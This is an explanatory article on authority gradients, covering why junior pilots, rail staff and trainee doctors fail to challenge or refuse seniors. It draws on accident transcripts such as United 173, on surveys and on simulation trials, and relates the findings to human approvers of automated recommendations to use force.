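# Authority gradients and the willingness of junior crew members to challenge or refuse

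## What is an authority gradient, and what counts as a challenge?

An authority gradient is the difference in rank, experience or perceived expertise between members of a crew. Any crew with a leader has one, and it is useful because someone has to decide when time is short. The gradient is steep when junior members find it hard to object to what the senior member is doing. Investigators of aviation, railway and hospital accidents have pointed to steep gradients in cases where a crew member had seen the danger but the person in charge carried on. The same difficulty arises wherever an organisation relies on a subordinate to catch a superior's error or withhold consent. One such subordinate is the person whose approval is needed to carry out a computer's recommendation to use force against someone or penalise them.

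*King of the castle* (Luva and Naweed, 2023) credits the phrase "trans-cockpit authority gradient" to the human-factors specialist Elwyn Edwards and dates it to 1988. That date is uncertain, because the researcher who opened *Trans-cockpit authority gradient* (2023), a thread on a pilots' forum, could trace the idea only through citations, to either 1975 or 1988. Later writers dropped "trans-cockpit" from the name and applied the idea to nurses and doctors, or to firefighters and ambulance crews. *Authority Gradients*, a reference article on aviation safety, notes that the hierarchy may be established or merely perceived. A junior who wrongly believes that the captain will not tolerate questions is therefore still on a steep gradient.

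### Where the gradient comes from

Formal rank is the most visible source of an authority gradient. US regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" over the operation of the aircraft, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quotes in *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, its account of a 1978 crash. The senior crew member usually has the most experience too. The captain in that crash had 27,638 flying hours, the first officer (the second pilot) had 5,209, and the flight engineer had 3,895 in his post. The FAA suggests that this gap may have made the two juniors more willing to rely on the captain and slower to question him.

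People infer expertise from status as well as from a record of being right. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) argue in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* that this inference, which they call status generalisation, explains behaviour that others had attributed to overbearing captains and timid first officers. They say the same process shapes influence between men and women, and between officers and enlisted personnel. If they are right, hiring bolder first officers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

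A captain's power over a junior's career can also contribute to the gradient. Foushee (1984), in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, describes a 1979 commuter-airline crash in which the captain apparently became incapacitated and the first officer failed to take control. The captain was a company vice-president with a gruff manner and a history of not answering first officers' remarks. The first officer was a recent hire, still on probation. The power to end a junior's employment can keep the junior as quiet as a captain's greater experience can, but only the experience gives the junior some reason to defer, since a captain with more hours probably does know better.

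An authority gradient can exist between two people even when neither is the other's boss. Luva and Naweed interviewed 55 railway network controllers, who authorise train movements, at eight organisations in Australia and New Zealand. They found that gradients arose between separate teams from how the organisations assigned blame, power and prestige to each role. An earlier review, *Authority gradients between team workers in the rail environment* (2021), reports that train drivers had described controllers as "God".

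### Tenerife, Portland and crew resource management

Two accidents turned the authority gradient from an observation about cockpit manners into a training subject. In March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing on the runway, and 583 people died. Accounts differ on what the KLM crew did. According to *Crew resource management in the ICU*, a steep gradient prevented them from challenging the captain's decision, after non-standard radio phrases and a language barrier had already confused the situation. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* (2026) is more exact. It reports that the first officer doubted they had clearance, and that the flight engineer did raise a question but then backed down.

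In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, called the crash an example of a recurring breakdown in cockpit teamwork. Foushee cites a review that supports this view. It found more than 60 jet accidents from 1968 to 1976 in which poor crew teamwork played a significant part.

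The Board urged airlines to teach captains participative management and everyone else in the cockpit assertiveness. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started the first crew resource management (CRM) programme in 1981. CRM trains crews to communicate, cross-check and make decisions together. Other airlines soon copied it, and regulators eventually made it compulsory.

### From noticing to stopping

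A crew can fail at any of several steps between a problem and its correction. The junior has to notice that something is wrong, then doubt the senior's handling of it rather than assume the senior knows something more. Juniors often express this doubt first as a hint, softening a warning into a question or an aside, which linguists call mitigated speech. The next step is to state the concern plainly, and to persist if nothing changes. If talking fails, the junior can decline to act. In the last step, the action stops because the senior relents, the junior takes over, or the action cannot continue without the junior.

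From here on, a challenge means telling a superior that a decision looks wrong, or recording that a system's output looks wrong. A hint does not count as a challenge. A refusal means declining to carry out or approve an action, with or without giving a reason.

Foushee's cases include both a weak challenge and a persistent one that the captain ignored. In the first, a twin-engined jet landed about 60 knots too fast and slid off the end of the runway. The evidence indicated that the first officer knew about the speed, but he made only a sheepish remark about a possible tailwind. In the second, a copilot repeatedly told his captain about a speed limit from air traffic control. The captain answered "I'll do what I want", nearly hit another aircraft, and finally told the copilot to look out of the window.

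In a third report, a copilot was reluctant to challenge even a captain he described as approachable. The captain climbed through his assigned altitude of 21,000 feet. The copilot first mentioned it too quietly, then said it again and pointed at the altimeter, and the captain corrected at once. The copilot blamed his reluctance on a habit, common among copilots, of double-checking everything before saying anything to a captain.

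Researchers now distinguish safety voice, which is speaking up about a perceived hazard to someone of equal or higher standing, from safety listening, which is how the others respond, whether by acting, agreeing, dismissing or ignoring. The distinction matters because silence is rare in the accident record. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) found that crews had spoken up in all but two of 172 recorded accidents. In a near-collision of two freight trains in New South Wales, the second crew member warned the driver several times about a stop signal, and the driver acknowledged the warnings but drove past the signal.

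### Where the objections failed on United 173

The flight had 189 people aboard. As the crew lowered the landing gear, a corroded joint gave way and the right-hand gear dropped with a thump. This disabled the switch behind the cockpit indicator, so the lights did not show that the gear was down. The captain held at 5,000 feet to check the fault and give the cabin crew time to prepare for an evacuation.

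According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the aircraft began holding at about 17:12 with some 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute. That was enough fuel for about an hour, and the engines stopped almost exactly an hour later.

The cockpit recorder captured what the crew said in between, and AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the official report, gives the time of each remark. At 17:46:52 the first officer asked the flight engineer how much fuel they had and was told 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later he asked the captain the same question. The captain answered "Five", and the first officer repeated the number. If he was worried, he had so far expressed it only by asking about the fuel.

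The clearest objection came at about 17:50, when the captain asked for a landing weight based on another fifteen minutes in the air, with three or four thousand pounds of fuel left. "Fifteen minutes?" said the first officer. The flight engineer said, "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna – really run us low on fuel here." He was right, because fifteen minutes would burn 3,300 pounds and leave about 1,700, enough for less than eight minutes of flying. Yet within seconds he had completed the landing card using the captain's figure of 3,000 pounds remaining. The captain then had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds at around 18:05.

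Nobody pressed the point. The first officer asked about fuel again at 17:56:53, and the answer was 4,000 pounds. The captain sent the flight engineer back to look at the cabin, which took four minutes. At 18:02:22 the engineer said, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." The captain replied with an instruction about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on touchdown. The plane was then about five nautical miles from the airport and heading away from it.

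At 18:06:40, about seventeen miles out, the captain said they were going in, and at almost the same moment the first officer reported that an engine was failing. The captain asked why twice, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." The first officer said they should get the aircraft on the ground only after that engine had failed, and the NTSB counts this statement as his first direct expression of a view. The aircraft crashed at about 18:15, killing ten people, including the flight engineer.

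The juniors' objections may have failed because they did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was, or because they grasped it and failed to get it across. The Board left both possibilities open. A voice recording cannot establish what either man believed, but there is some evidence for the first explanation. The flight engineer seemed as surprised as the captain when the engines quit ("Five thousand in there ... but we lost it"), which is hard to reconcile with his having foreseen exhaustion and kept quiet out of deference. But when he went back to the captain's figure at 17:50, it looks much like deference, as does the way the first officer kept asking questions he had just heard answered.

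It does show that one of them plainly stated a concern but went no further. Neither converted pounds of fuel into minutes of flying time or said that they had to land by a particular time. "About three on the fuel" told the captain how much was left, but he had to work out what that meant while he was focused on the landing gear. The captain also failed to listen, and the Board put this first, giving the probable cause as his failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's advisories.

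### Voice and veto

Even if the flight engineer had persisted, the captain would have been free to ignore him. United's operations manual told crew members who noticed an unsafe departure from procedure to "immediately advise the captain", so that he could "take appropriate action", and their duty went no further. Voice in general has the same limit, because the person in charge can choose not to act on it.

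A veto is a refusal that stops the act, because the act needs the refuser's consent and nobody else can supply it. Many arrangements look like vetoes but fall short. The US rules that the FAA quotes bar a captain from continuing towards an airport if either he or the airline's dispatcher on the ground thinks the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the captain thinks there is no safer procedure. Because of that exception, the dispatcher does not have a veto. At Tenerife, the rules required clearance from the control tower before take-off, but the captain opened the throttles without it. If the rules require consent but the act can physically proceed without it, the requirement protects people only as long as everyone obeys the rule and understands the radio messages.

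In the opposite failure, a junior has the power to stop the act but doesn't use it. In the Waterfall rail accident in New South Wales, a train entered a 60 km/h curve at 117 km/h, probably after the driver's heart had stopped, and seven people died. The guard took no action. The inquiry blamed the authority gradient between drivers and guards, which had left guards reluctant to stop a train even in an emergency.

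An approver is the person whose consent the rules require before anyone carries out an automated recommendation to use force or apply a penalty. In principle, an approver is better placed to stop an action than a first officer. An aircraft keeps flying while the first officer hesitates, which favours the captain's plan, whereas an approver withholds consent by doing nothing. The approver also doesn't have to hint, state a concern or persist, because a refusal needs no reason.

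An approver still has to notice a problem and doubt the recommendation. This may be harder than it was at Portland, where the flight engineer had fuel gauges in front of him. An approver who sees only the recommendation may have nothing to check it against, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If the approver voices a doubt but approves anyway, the person affected is no better off than if the approver had no doubt.

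A junior's refusal stops an act only if the act cannot go ahead without the junior's approval. If a supervisor can approve in the junior's place or pass the case to a more willing colleague, or if the system goes ahead when a timer runs out, the junior can object but cannot veto the act, regardless of the job description.

### Mistakes and intended orders

Everyone on United 173 wanted to land safely, and the captain asked for an approach within half a minute of hearing the word "fuel". When a superior is making a mistake, a junior's challenge only needs to inform him, because he shares the junior's aim and will act on the information if he gets it in time and understands it. Most of what airlines teach about speaking up relies on this.

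Refusing an order that the superior means to give is different from pointing out a mistake. The captain who ignored the speed limit is the closest of these cockpit cases. He had heard the limit several times and did not care, so repeating it gave him no new information. Suppose a commander wants to strike a house and needs an approver's consent. If the commander believes the house holds fighters but it actually holds a family, a clear statement from the approver may be enough to save them. If the commander knows about the family and wants the strike anyway, the same statement changes nothing, and the family's safety depends on whether the approver refuses and whether anyone can bypass the refusal. Refusal also puts the junior at greater risk, because a superior whose order has been blocked has reason to punish, while a captain saved from a crash has reason to be grateful.

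A junior often can't tell whether a superior is unaware of the facts or knows them and has given the order anyway. Stating the concern plainly is one way to find out. If the superior replies that they know the facts and the order stands, arguing further about the facts is useless, and the junior must either comply or refuse.

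## How often do junior pilots challenge a captain?

Nobody knows how often junior pilots challenge captains on ordinary flights, because airlines guard that data. Researchers have instead counted objections in accident transcripts and asked crew members to recall times when they kept quiet. In the transcripts, someone spoke up before almost every accident, yet airline crew members say they stay silent about half the time. Both can be true, because a crew counts as having spoken up if any member raises any hazard, even if nobody challenges the captain's decision.

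### What the accident transcripts contain

Noort and colleagues began with 372 transcripts from three online databases. They dropped duplicates and transcripts they could not retrieve or that were not in English, which left 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. These killed 11,001 people, roughly 15% of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over that period. They split each transcript into turns, a turn being everything one person says before somebody else speaks, and analysed the 14,128 turns they could assign to a captain, first officer or flight engineer. Juniors spoke slightly more than half of them.

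Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker pointed out a potentially dangerous situation or expressed concern. Reading out a checklist did not count unless the speaker also expressed a concern. The assistants then scored the response over the next three turns: 2 for immediate action, 1 for verbal agreement, 0 for no response and −1 for disagreement or another negative reply. The assistants agreed fairly well on what counted as safety voice, but the researchers checked this on only two transcripts.

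Flight crew spoke up in 170 of the 172 accidents. One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed, so the crew may never have had a hazard to mention. On average, 14% of a crew's speaking turns contained safety voice, with a range from about 1% on Asiana Airlines 214 to 67% on PSA 182.

Safety voice is a much broader category than juniors challenging captains. It can include hints, a captain's own remarks about the weather, and remarks that come too late to matter. In one of the paper's coding examples, from the last minutes of United 173, the first officer said "We can't make anything" and the captain told him to declare a mayday. The coders scored this as safety voice followed by immediate action, the best response on their scale, although the engines were already flaming out. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed,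 but the crew had too little time to respond and 24 people died.

### How captains responded

The average response scored 0.89, just below the score for verbal agreement. Every response was favourable in 82 accidents, while in 33 the crew responded badly at least twice. Captains who won't listen therefore cannot be the usual explanation for these accidents. However, a favourable score is weak evidence of good listening if it includes exchanges like the one on United 173.

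Juniors got worse responses than captains did. They also spoke up less in transcripts with poorer listening, though listening accounted for under 5% of the variation. Noort and colleagues conclude that a bad response discourages later objections. That is plausible, but they compared averages for whole transcripts, so they could not tell whether the bad response came first.

In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) looked more closely at the replies in 45 incidents, of which 15 involved deaths, 15 only damage and 15 neither. Listeners rarely dismissed a concern openly. More often, they carried on talking about something else. On Kalitta 808, a cargo flight approaching Guantanamo Bay, the flight engineer said, "You know, we're not gettin' our airspeed back there." The captain, who was looking for a light that marked the runway, replied, "Where's the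 strobe?" When the others later warned of a stall, he told them, "I got it, back off," and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

Disagreement can be a good response, however. After an engine tore off Trans-Air Service 671, the first officer suggested landing at a military airfield, but the captain refused because he thought the runway was too short. The first officer asked the controller how long it was. When the controller answered 4,000 metres, the captain said "Oh yeah, OK", and they landed there safely. Because the captain had given a reason, the first officer could check and correct it. On the 2021 scale, a refusal of this kind scores below ignoring the first officer. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, instead judge a response by whether the listener engages with the concern, so they count a reasoned refusal as listening.

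Adding near misses does not show how often juniors speak up. The 15 incidents without harm all came from recordings of radio traffic, which leave out anything the pilots said only to each other. The researchers also excluded incidents in which nobody spoke up.

### Before and after crew resource management

Noort's team found that the share of speaking turns containing safety voice fell over the decades, although they had expected crews to speak up more after airlines began CRM training around 1981. The year of the accident alone accounted for a quarter of the variation between transcripts. Listening improved over the same period. The paper's conclusion contradicts its own results by stating that voice improved after CRM.

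The fall in voice does not necessarily mean that CRM failed. Noort and colleagues suggest that a first officer whose captain listens the first time has no need to repeat the warning. They also point out that CRM may have prevented accidents, which would therefore be missing from the sample of transcripts. If CRM prevented accidents among crews that communicated well, the remaining accidents would increasingly involve crews that did not. Investigators did attribute a growing share of the accidents to poor crew interaction.

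Older recorders also kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, while those made since the early 2000s keep two hours. A longer recording contains more routine conversation, which lowers the share of turns about hazards even if the crew mentions hazards just as many times. The recording from Asiana 214, which had the lowest share in the sample, ran just over two hours.

The evidence that listening improved is weaker than the paper suggests, because the printed statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports an F statistic of 1.685 with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.001, but those F and degrees-of-freedom values give a p-value of about 0.2, far from statistically significant. The result that juniors got worse responses than captains has the same inconsistency. A misprint in the degrees of freedom could explain both, but readers cannot confirm this from the paper.

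How much crews spoke up and listened changed over time mainly at airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less inclined to accept unequal power as normal. Noort and colleagues measured power distance with social psychologist Geert Hofstede's national index, which runs from roughly 0 to 100. When the index was 50 points higher, the odds that a junior pilot raised a hazard in a given speaking turn were about a third lower. Captains spoke up more in high-power-distance countries. The index did not predict how well captains listened to juniors, so the cultural difference seems to be in what juniors are willing to say.

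That finding depends on rough data. The researchers did not know the pilots' nationalities, so they gave each pilot the score of the country where the airline was registered. A Dutch first officer at a Korean airline would count as Korean. They also dropped foreign-language transcripts that investigators had not translated into English, which may have left fewer transcripts from the countries where a cultural effect would be easiest to see.

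The sample also includes only accidents. If a first officer talks a captain out of a bad landing, the flight ends normally and no investigator publishes the conversation. The transcripts therefore cannot show how often a challenge works. They also cannot reveal doubts that nobody voiced, so researchers have had to ask crews about those.

### What crews say about their own silence

In the largest survey, *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), 1,751 airline crew members reported staying silent in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often, and captains least. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. HuffPost reported that first officers in particular worried about getting a reputation as a troublemaker, and that even captains sometimes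 held back for fear of upsetting the crew. Age, gender and length of service made no apparent difference.

In an older survey of 249 British airline pilots, nearly 40% of first officers similarly said they had failed more than once to tell a captain about a safety concern. They said they wanted to avoid conflict and deferred to the captain's experience and authority. A Flight Safety Foundation article on a 2009 crash dates the survey report to 1992, but its reference is to a 1983 symposium. If the earlier date is right, most of these pilots would have answered before receiving training in crew resource management (CRM).

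Surveys like these rely on memory, and a first officer may forget a doubt that turned out to be unfounded or remember one as clearer than it was. Simulator experiments avoid this problem. In a 1970s simulator experiment described in *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, an article from The Conversation, captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing, and nearly one in four first officers failed to take over the controls. These first officers did not have to argue with anyone, but some may have been slow to notice that the captain appeared unconscious. According to the article, a result this bad is unlikely today because cockpits have changed so much.

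Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* cites a 1994 NTSB review of major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 as evidence that in many cases crew members did not monitor one another or step in when something went wrong. Failing to monitor is different from keeping quiet, because a first officer who never noticed an error could not have challenged it.

### Why both findings can be true

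The surveys count situations, whereas the accident study counts flights. Suppose a crew voices each concern with a probability of one half, independently of the others. If six concerns arise during a flight, the chance that the crew voices at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%. This hypothetical crew stays silent about half its concerns on average, yet the result is almost the same as the share of accidents in which Noort and colleagues found safety voice. Real concerns are not independent, since a captain who frightens a first officer out of one objection will probably frighten him out of the next. But the accident crews had many opportunities to speak up, as the coders scored 1,090 responses to safety voice, more than six per accident.

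Crew members also have stronger reasons to speak up before an accident than in most of the situations recalled in surveys. The hazard was usually severe, it became more obvious as the flight went on, and the speaker's own life was at risk.

The crash of Korean Air cargo flight 8509 can support both findings. According to *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, the first officer noticed a domineering captain's catastrophic error but did nothing for fear of reprisal, and the aircraft hit the ground less than a minute after take-off. The first officer's fear is an inference, because everyone aboard died. The flight is also among the 172 accidents and is not one of the two without safety voice, so somebody on the flight deck must have raised a hazard, even if the first officer stayed silent.

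For anyone designing an approval process, the surveys are a better guide than the accident study to whether a particular junior will object to a particular decision. On average across all ranks, half of concerns go unspoken, and first officers were above that average. The accident study is better evidence that getting juniors to say something is not enough.

### Hints from juniors, commands from captains

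Junior pilots often soften what they say, which is called mitigated speech. Fischer and the NASA psychologist Judith Orasanu gave 157 US airline pilots eight written scenarios in which the pilot at the controls was making a mistake. In one, the aircraft was heading for heavy rain 25 miles away, in an area with reported thunderstorms, and each pilot wrote down exactly what they would say to avoid the rain. The scenarios were identical except that the 69 captains were correcting a first officer and the 88 first officers were correcting a captain.

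Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right," while first officers mostly hinted, with remarks like "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a return is an echo on the radar screen). When proposing an action they would take themselves, first officers asked for the captain's agreement 57% of the time, whereas captains announced what they were going to do 91% of the time.

Higher risk made both groups more direct, but first officers still hinted more than they did anything else. When the risk was high, they were less direct about mistakes that were more embarrassing for the captain. This is a problem because a captain most needs a clear correction after a serious mistake in a dangerous situation.

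Among 376 pilots from three European countries, captains were also more direct than first officers, although the gap was smaller than among American men. In one of the European groups, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. In a comparison with 28 American women, rank, not gender, predicted who gave commands.

When 63 pilots rated the same kinds of statement, both captains and first officers judged commands less effective than statements that appealed to a shared duty, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now." They rated statements even more effective when the speaker gave a reason. Captains even rated hints highly, but they were reading them on paper, with nothing else to do. The captain of Kalitta 808 heard a hint about airspeed while he was searching for a runway light and, like the captain of United 173, had to work out for himself what it meant.

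### A question instead of a go-around

An Empire Airlines crash in Texas shows what can happen when a junior pilot asks permission for something she already knows she should do. On 27 January 2009, two pilots were flying a twin-engined cargo plane towards Lubbock in icing conditions, with the first officer at the controls. When she called for the flaps, which give a wing extra lift at low speed, those on the left extended only partway and those on the right did not move. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, both pilots had learned to respond to a flap problem by abandoning the approach and climbing away, known as going around, but neither did so. The captain started troubleshooting without telling her his plan, and the stall warning sounded repeatedly as the aircraft slowed.

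The first officer asked whether she should go around, and the captain said no. At 700 feet he took the controls and continued the approach. She said nothing more. The aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, seriously injuring the captain.

She told investigators that her question was a way of saying, "without stepping on toes", that she wanted to go around. But asking left the decision to the captain, and once he had said no, she could only pursue a go-around by openly disagreeing with him. She said she had trusted that he had a good reason. She was still worried after he took over, felt she should have called for a go-around again, and did not know why she had kept quiet.

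The NTSB blamed a steep authority gradient. The captain had 13,935 flight hours and long experience of icing, and colleagues called him a "guru". The first officer had 2,109 hours and had rarely flown in ice. Captains who had flown with her told investigators that she was generally willing to stand her ground, so timidity is not an obvious explanation. They also said she asked a lot of questions about skills she already had, which suggests that she underrated her own judgement.

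### Expertise and the captain's title

The Empire captain was more experienced, so some deference made sense. It made less sense once the stall warning sounded, because the procedure then called for full power regardless of who was in charge. A captain's rank can make people overestimate what he knows, even when they have no evidence that he is more skilled.

Milanovich and colleagues gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled "pilot" and the other "copilot". The label alone led the students to rate the "pilot" higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability. They even rated him higher on teaching ability, which the researchers had included because it had nothing to do with the job. But the students were judging people on paper, so the experiment does not measure how large the effect is between two pilots who have flown together for a week.

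The same bias can make a captain discount a good warning. In 2011, the first officer of First Air 6560 noticed that the aircraft was drifting off course on approach to an airport in the Canadian Arctic. He warned the captain repeatedly and suggested going around. The captain, who knew the region far better, believed that the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments. The aircraft crashed, killing twelve people. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* attributes the captain's mistake to the first officer's inexperience, which made the warnings easy to dismiss. But the captain's theory about the instruments was also plausible, and it might have misled him no matter who gave the warnings.

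### When the junior stops seeing the danger

A captain can also change what a junior thinks is safe, so the junior has no objection to suppress. In *Hierarchy in the cockpit* (2022), Fabre, Matton and colleagues asked student pilots near the end of their training whether to continue or abandon a series of landings. The students decided first alone and then alongside a captain, whom the researchers had told to choose landing in all but the most extreme cases.

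With the captain beside them, the students chose to land more often in moderately risky scenarios, even before they knew his decision. The researchers suspect that the students wanted to look competent. In highly risky scenarios, the students shifted further towards landing after learning that he would land.

Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, a summary of the study, reports that it had only 17 participants, all men, who each judged 50 scenarios. The captain flew the Airbus A380, the largest airliner in service, and greeted them in uniform to maximize the difference in status. Students who saw him as more authoritative shifted more after his decision, but the shift had no clear relation to how trustworthy they found him. Students also took longer to oppose him than to agree with him.

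The study found no clear link to trust, but with 17 people this is weak evidence that trust does not matter. The students always decided alone first, so growing familiarity with the task could explain some of the initial rise in risk-taking. In the most dangerous scenarios, most students insisted at least once on landing when the captain called for a go-around, which looks more like overconfidence than deference.

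If the main effect is real, telling junior pilots to speak up won't prevent some dangerous decisions, because the juniors will sincerely agree with them. One remedy would be to have the junior record a judgement before hearing the captain's. That would not have helped with the moderately risky landings, where the captain's presence alone was enough to sway the junior.

### A crew that refused to take off

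A refusal was decisive in one of the near misses that Pandolfo and colleagues analysed. In 1999, United 1448 landed at night in thick fog, took a wrong turn and ended up at the edge of the runway it had just left. The controller had no radar that showed aircraft on the ground, and a FedEx aircraft that she had cleared for take-off passed close over the United crew's heads. The crew told her that somebody had just taken off nearby, but she believed they were somewhere else. When they tried several more times to explain where they were, she told them "Please don't talk" because she had other things to do.

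The controller then cleared US Airways 2998 to take off. Its crew had been listening on the radio and answered that they would "stay clear of all runways" until someone worked out what was happening. The controller still insisted that the United aircraft was nowhere near the runway, but she let the US Airways crew wait. While their flight held up her traffic, she asked United 1448 for its exact position, and she and the United crew worked out where it was.

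The US Airways pilots had advantages that a first officer lacks. The controller was not their boss and could not make them take off, and waiting would only delay them. The Empire first officer was flying when she asked about going around, and she could have started the climb without asking. Her captain could still have taken the controls from her, as he did at 700 feet. Neither the United crew, who had described the danger several times, nor the US Airways crew changed the controller's mind, but the US Airways crew stayed off the runway.

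## What do trainee doctors do when a senior gives a wrong order?

Many trainees carry out the order. In one Canadian simulation, about six in ten trainee anaesthetists gave blood to a patient who had explicitly refused it, after a senior doctor asked them to. In several other simulations, most trainees objected to the senior's mistake. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the senior says beforehand and on whether the order is a slip or a deliberate decision, but the trials are too small to confirm this.

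### How the simulations work

In a high-fidelity simulation, a trainee treats a mannequin in a realistic operating theatre or ward, where monitors show a pulse and oxygen level that change as a real patient's would. Other people play the rest of the team. The senior doctor is a confederate, an actor who secretly follows the researchers' script, which includes a wrong decision. The researchers record what the trainee does and then reveal the deception.

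Researchers can run the same simulated emergency dozens of times and change only the senior's manner, which they can't do with a real accident such as United 173. They know exactly when the senior gives the wrong order, so they can measure how long the trainee takes to object and see whether the trainee carries out the order anyway.

The American Medical Association reported a survey in which residents (doctors in specialist training) were much less likely to say they would speak up about a threat to a patient's safety if the person responsible was an attending physician, a fully qualified senior, than if it was a fellow resident. Surveys like this show whom residents find hard to challenge, but not how many would give in after the first rebuff.

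The method works only if trainees believe the set-up. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2021) told students that the study was about personality, and dropped one who had guessed its real purpose. Even a student who suspects nothing knows that the patient is a mannequin. This could make students bolder, since an awkward scene has few consequences in a training exercise, or more passive, since nobody will die.

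### Blood for a patient who had refused it

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested 49 anaesthesia residents at two Ontario universities. They told the residents that the exercise was about teamwork. They introduced a confederate as a newly hired consultant (the equivalent of an attending) with whom the residents could expect to work on their next rotation, so the residents seemed to risk real consequences if they annoyed this person.

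The researchers randomly assigned residents to a hierarchical or non-hierarchical team, in which actors played the consultant, a surgeon and two nurses. During a staged emergency, the consultant asked the resident to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness. The residents knew that the patient had refused transfusions under any circumstances on religious grounds. In the hierarchical team, 62% of residents gave the blood, compared with 57% in the non-hierarchical team.

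The friendlier team did not lead residents to object more forcefully either. The researchers scored each objection on a scale from low marks for hints and isolated questions to high marks for a direct challenge, and the median scores of the two groups did not differ. However, final-year residents typically challenged the consultant effectively, whereas second-year residents typically asked only one question or stated only one concern.

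The trial had only about 25 residents in each group, so it is weak evidence that a team's manner has no effect. Its results are compatible with a friendlier team reducing compliance by as much as 30 percentage points. They are stronger evidence that a friendly team is not enough to prevent compliance, because more than half of the residents in that group still gave the blood.

Some residents may have been acting on their own judgement that saving the patient's life mattered more than the refusal, rather than deferring to the consultant. In interviews afterwards, residents talked mostly about the hierarchy, but that was also what the interviewers asked about.

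### How residents explained their compliance

The team debriefed the residents and taught them ways to challenge a senior. A research assistant with no power over the residents then interviewed 44 of them. The residents had felt "the need to listen to their attending physician", according to the AMA's *Challenging the “hidden curricula” in residency programs*. Many described fear and intimidation. One had come in early on the first day of residency to prepare a patient's drugs. The senior anaesthetist threw the drugs in the bin and did not speak to the resident until after lunch.

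Residents had learned to avoid conflict by phrasing objections as questions. One had planned to say what she or he felt "in the form of a question" so that the consultant would not take it as a challenge. *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) describes interviews with 18 surgical residents about their concerns over supervisors' decisions. Most of them also raised those concerns as questions, as the first officer in the Empire Airlines crash did.

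Residents also placed responsibility on their seniors. One had connected the bag of blood to the patient's drip but did not think he had "given blood", because somebody else had made the decision. Another cared most that regulators would not hold him responsible if they ever investigated a case, since he had followed his attending's directions.

The researchers compared the five residents who had challenged most strongly with the five who had challenged least. The strong challengers seemed more aware of how a challenge could help the patient, while the others seemed more aware of the consequences for themselves. This impression comes from only ten people, who explained their behavior after learning that they had been in an experiment on authority. But most residents said they would have behaved the same way with a real patient, and even after the debriefing, some insisted that they would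 still avoid conflict.

Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, heard similar reasoning from eight obstetrics residents. In their simulation, the baby's heart trace showed that an urgent caesarean was needed, but the supervising doctor did nothing. Some residents only reported the trace. Others tried to steer the supervisor towards the right conclusion without saying anything as explicit as "this baby might die". When this failed, residents told themselves that the delay probably made no difference or that the supervisor was now responsible.

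In *A behavioural study of obedience*, a doctor following a script kept trying to insert a breathing tube as the patient's oxygen fell. When students objected, he said, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." Of the 59 students, 21 never directly challenged him, and all 21 had heard him say this. Another 28 heard it and challenged him anyway, some by replying that they were responsible for the patient too.

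That does not prove the line silenced anyone. The other ten students never heard it because they challenged the doctor first. Testing the line's effect would have required a group in which he never said it. The recordings do show a few students backing away from the bed and giving up almost as soon as they heard it.

### A surgeon who asked for opinions

A senior's words had a much larger effect in a trial by Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*. They taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each student assist a surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon told some students, "Your opinion is important," and the others, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later he told every student to cut without burning first.

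The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged ones (30%). Allowing for the small sample, the true difference is probably at least 30 percentage points. The two groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training, so the encouraged students were probably not bolder to begin with.

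*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect of the senior's manner. In the study, 34 anaesthesia trainees went through a simulated airway emergency with a senior who behaved either hierarchically or inclusively. They had four chances to challenge clearly wrong decisions. On the same kind of scale that Sydor and colleagues used, the trainees' median best score was 3.0 with the hierarchical senior and 3.5 with the inclusive one.

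The p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the senior's manner made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. I would not take this result as evidence that the inclusive style doesn't work, because the gap is in the expected direction and 34 people are too few to detect a moderate effect.

### Why the trials disagree

Chance could only just explain the difference between the results of the transfusion trial and the surgery trial. The transfusion results are compatible with a friendlier team reducing compliance by up to about 30 percentage points, which is roughly the smallest reduction compatible with the surgery results.

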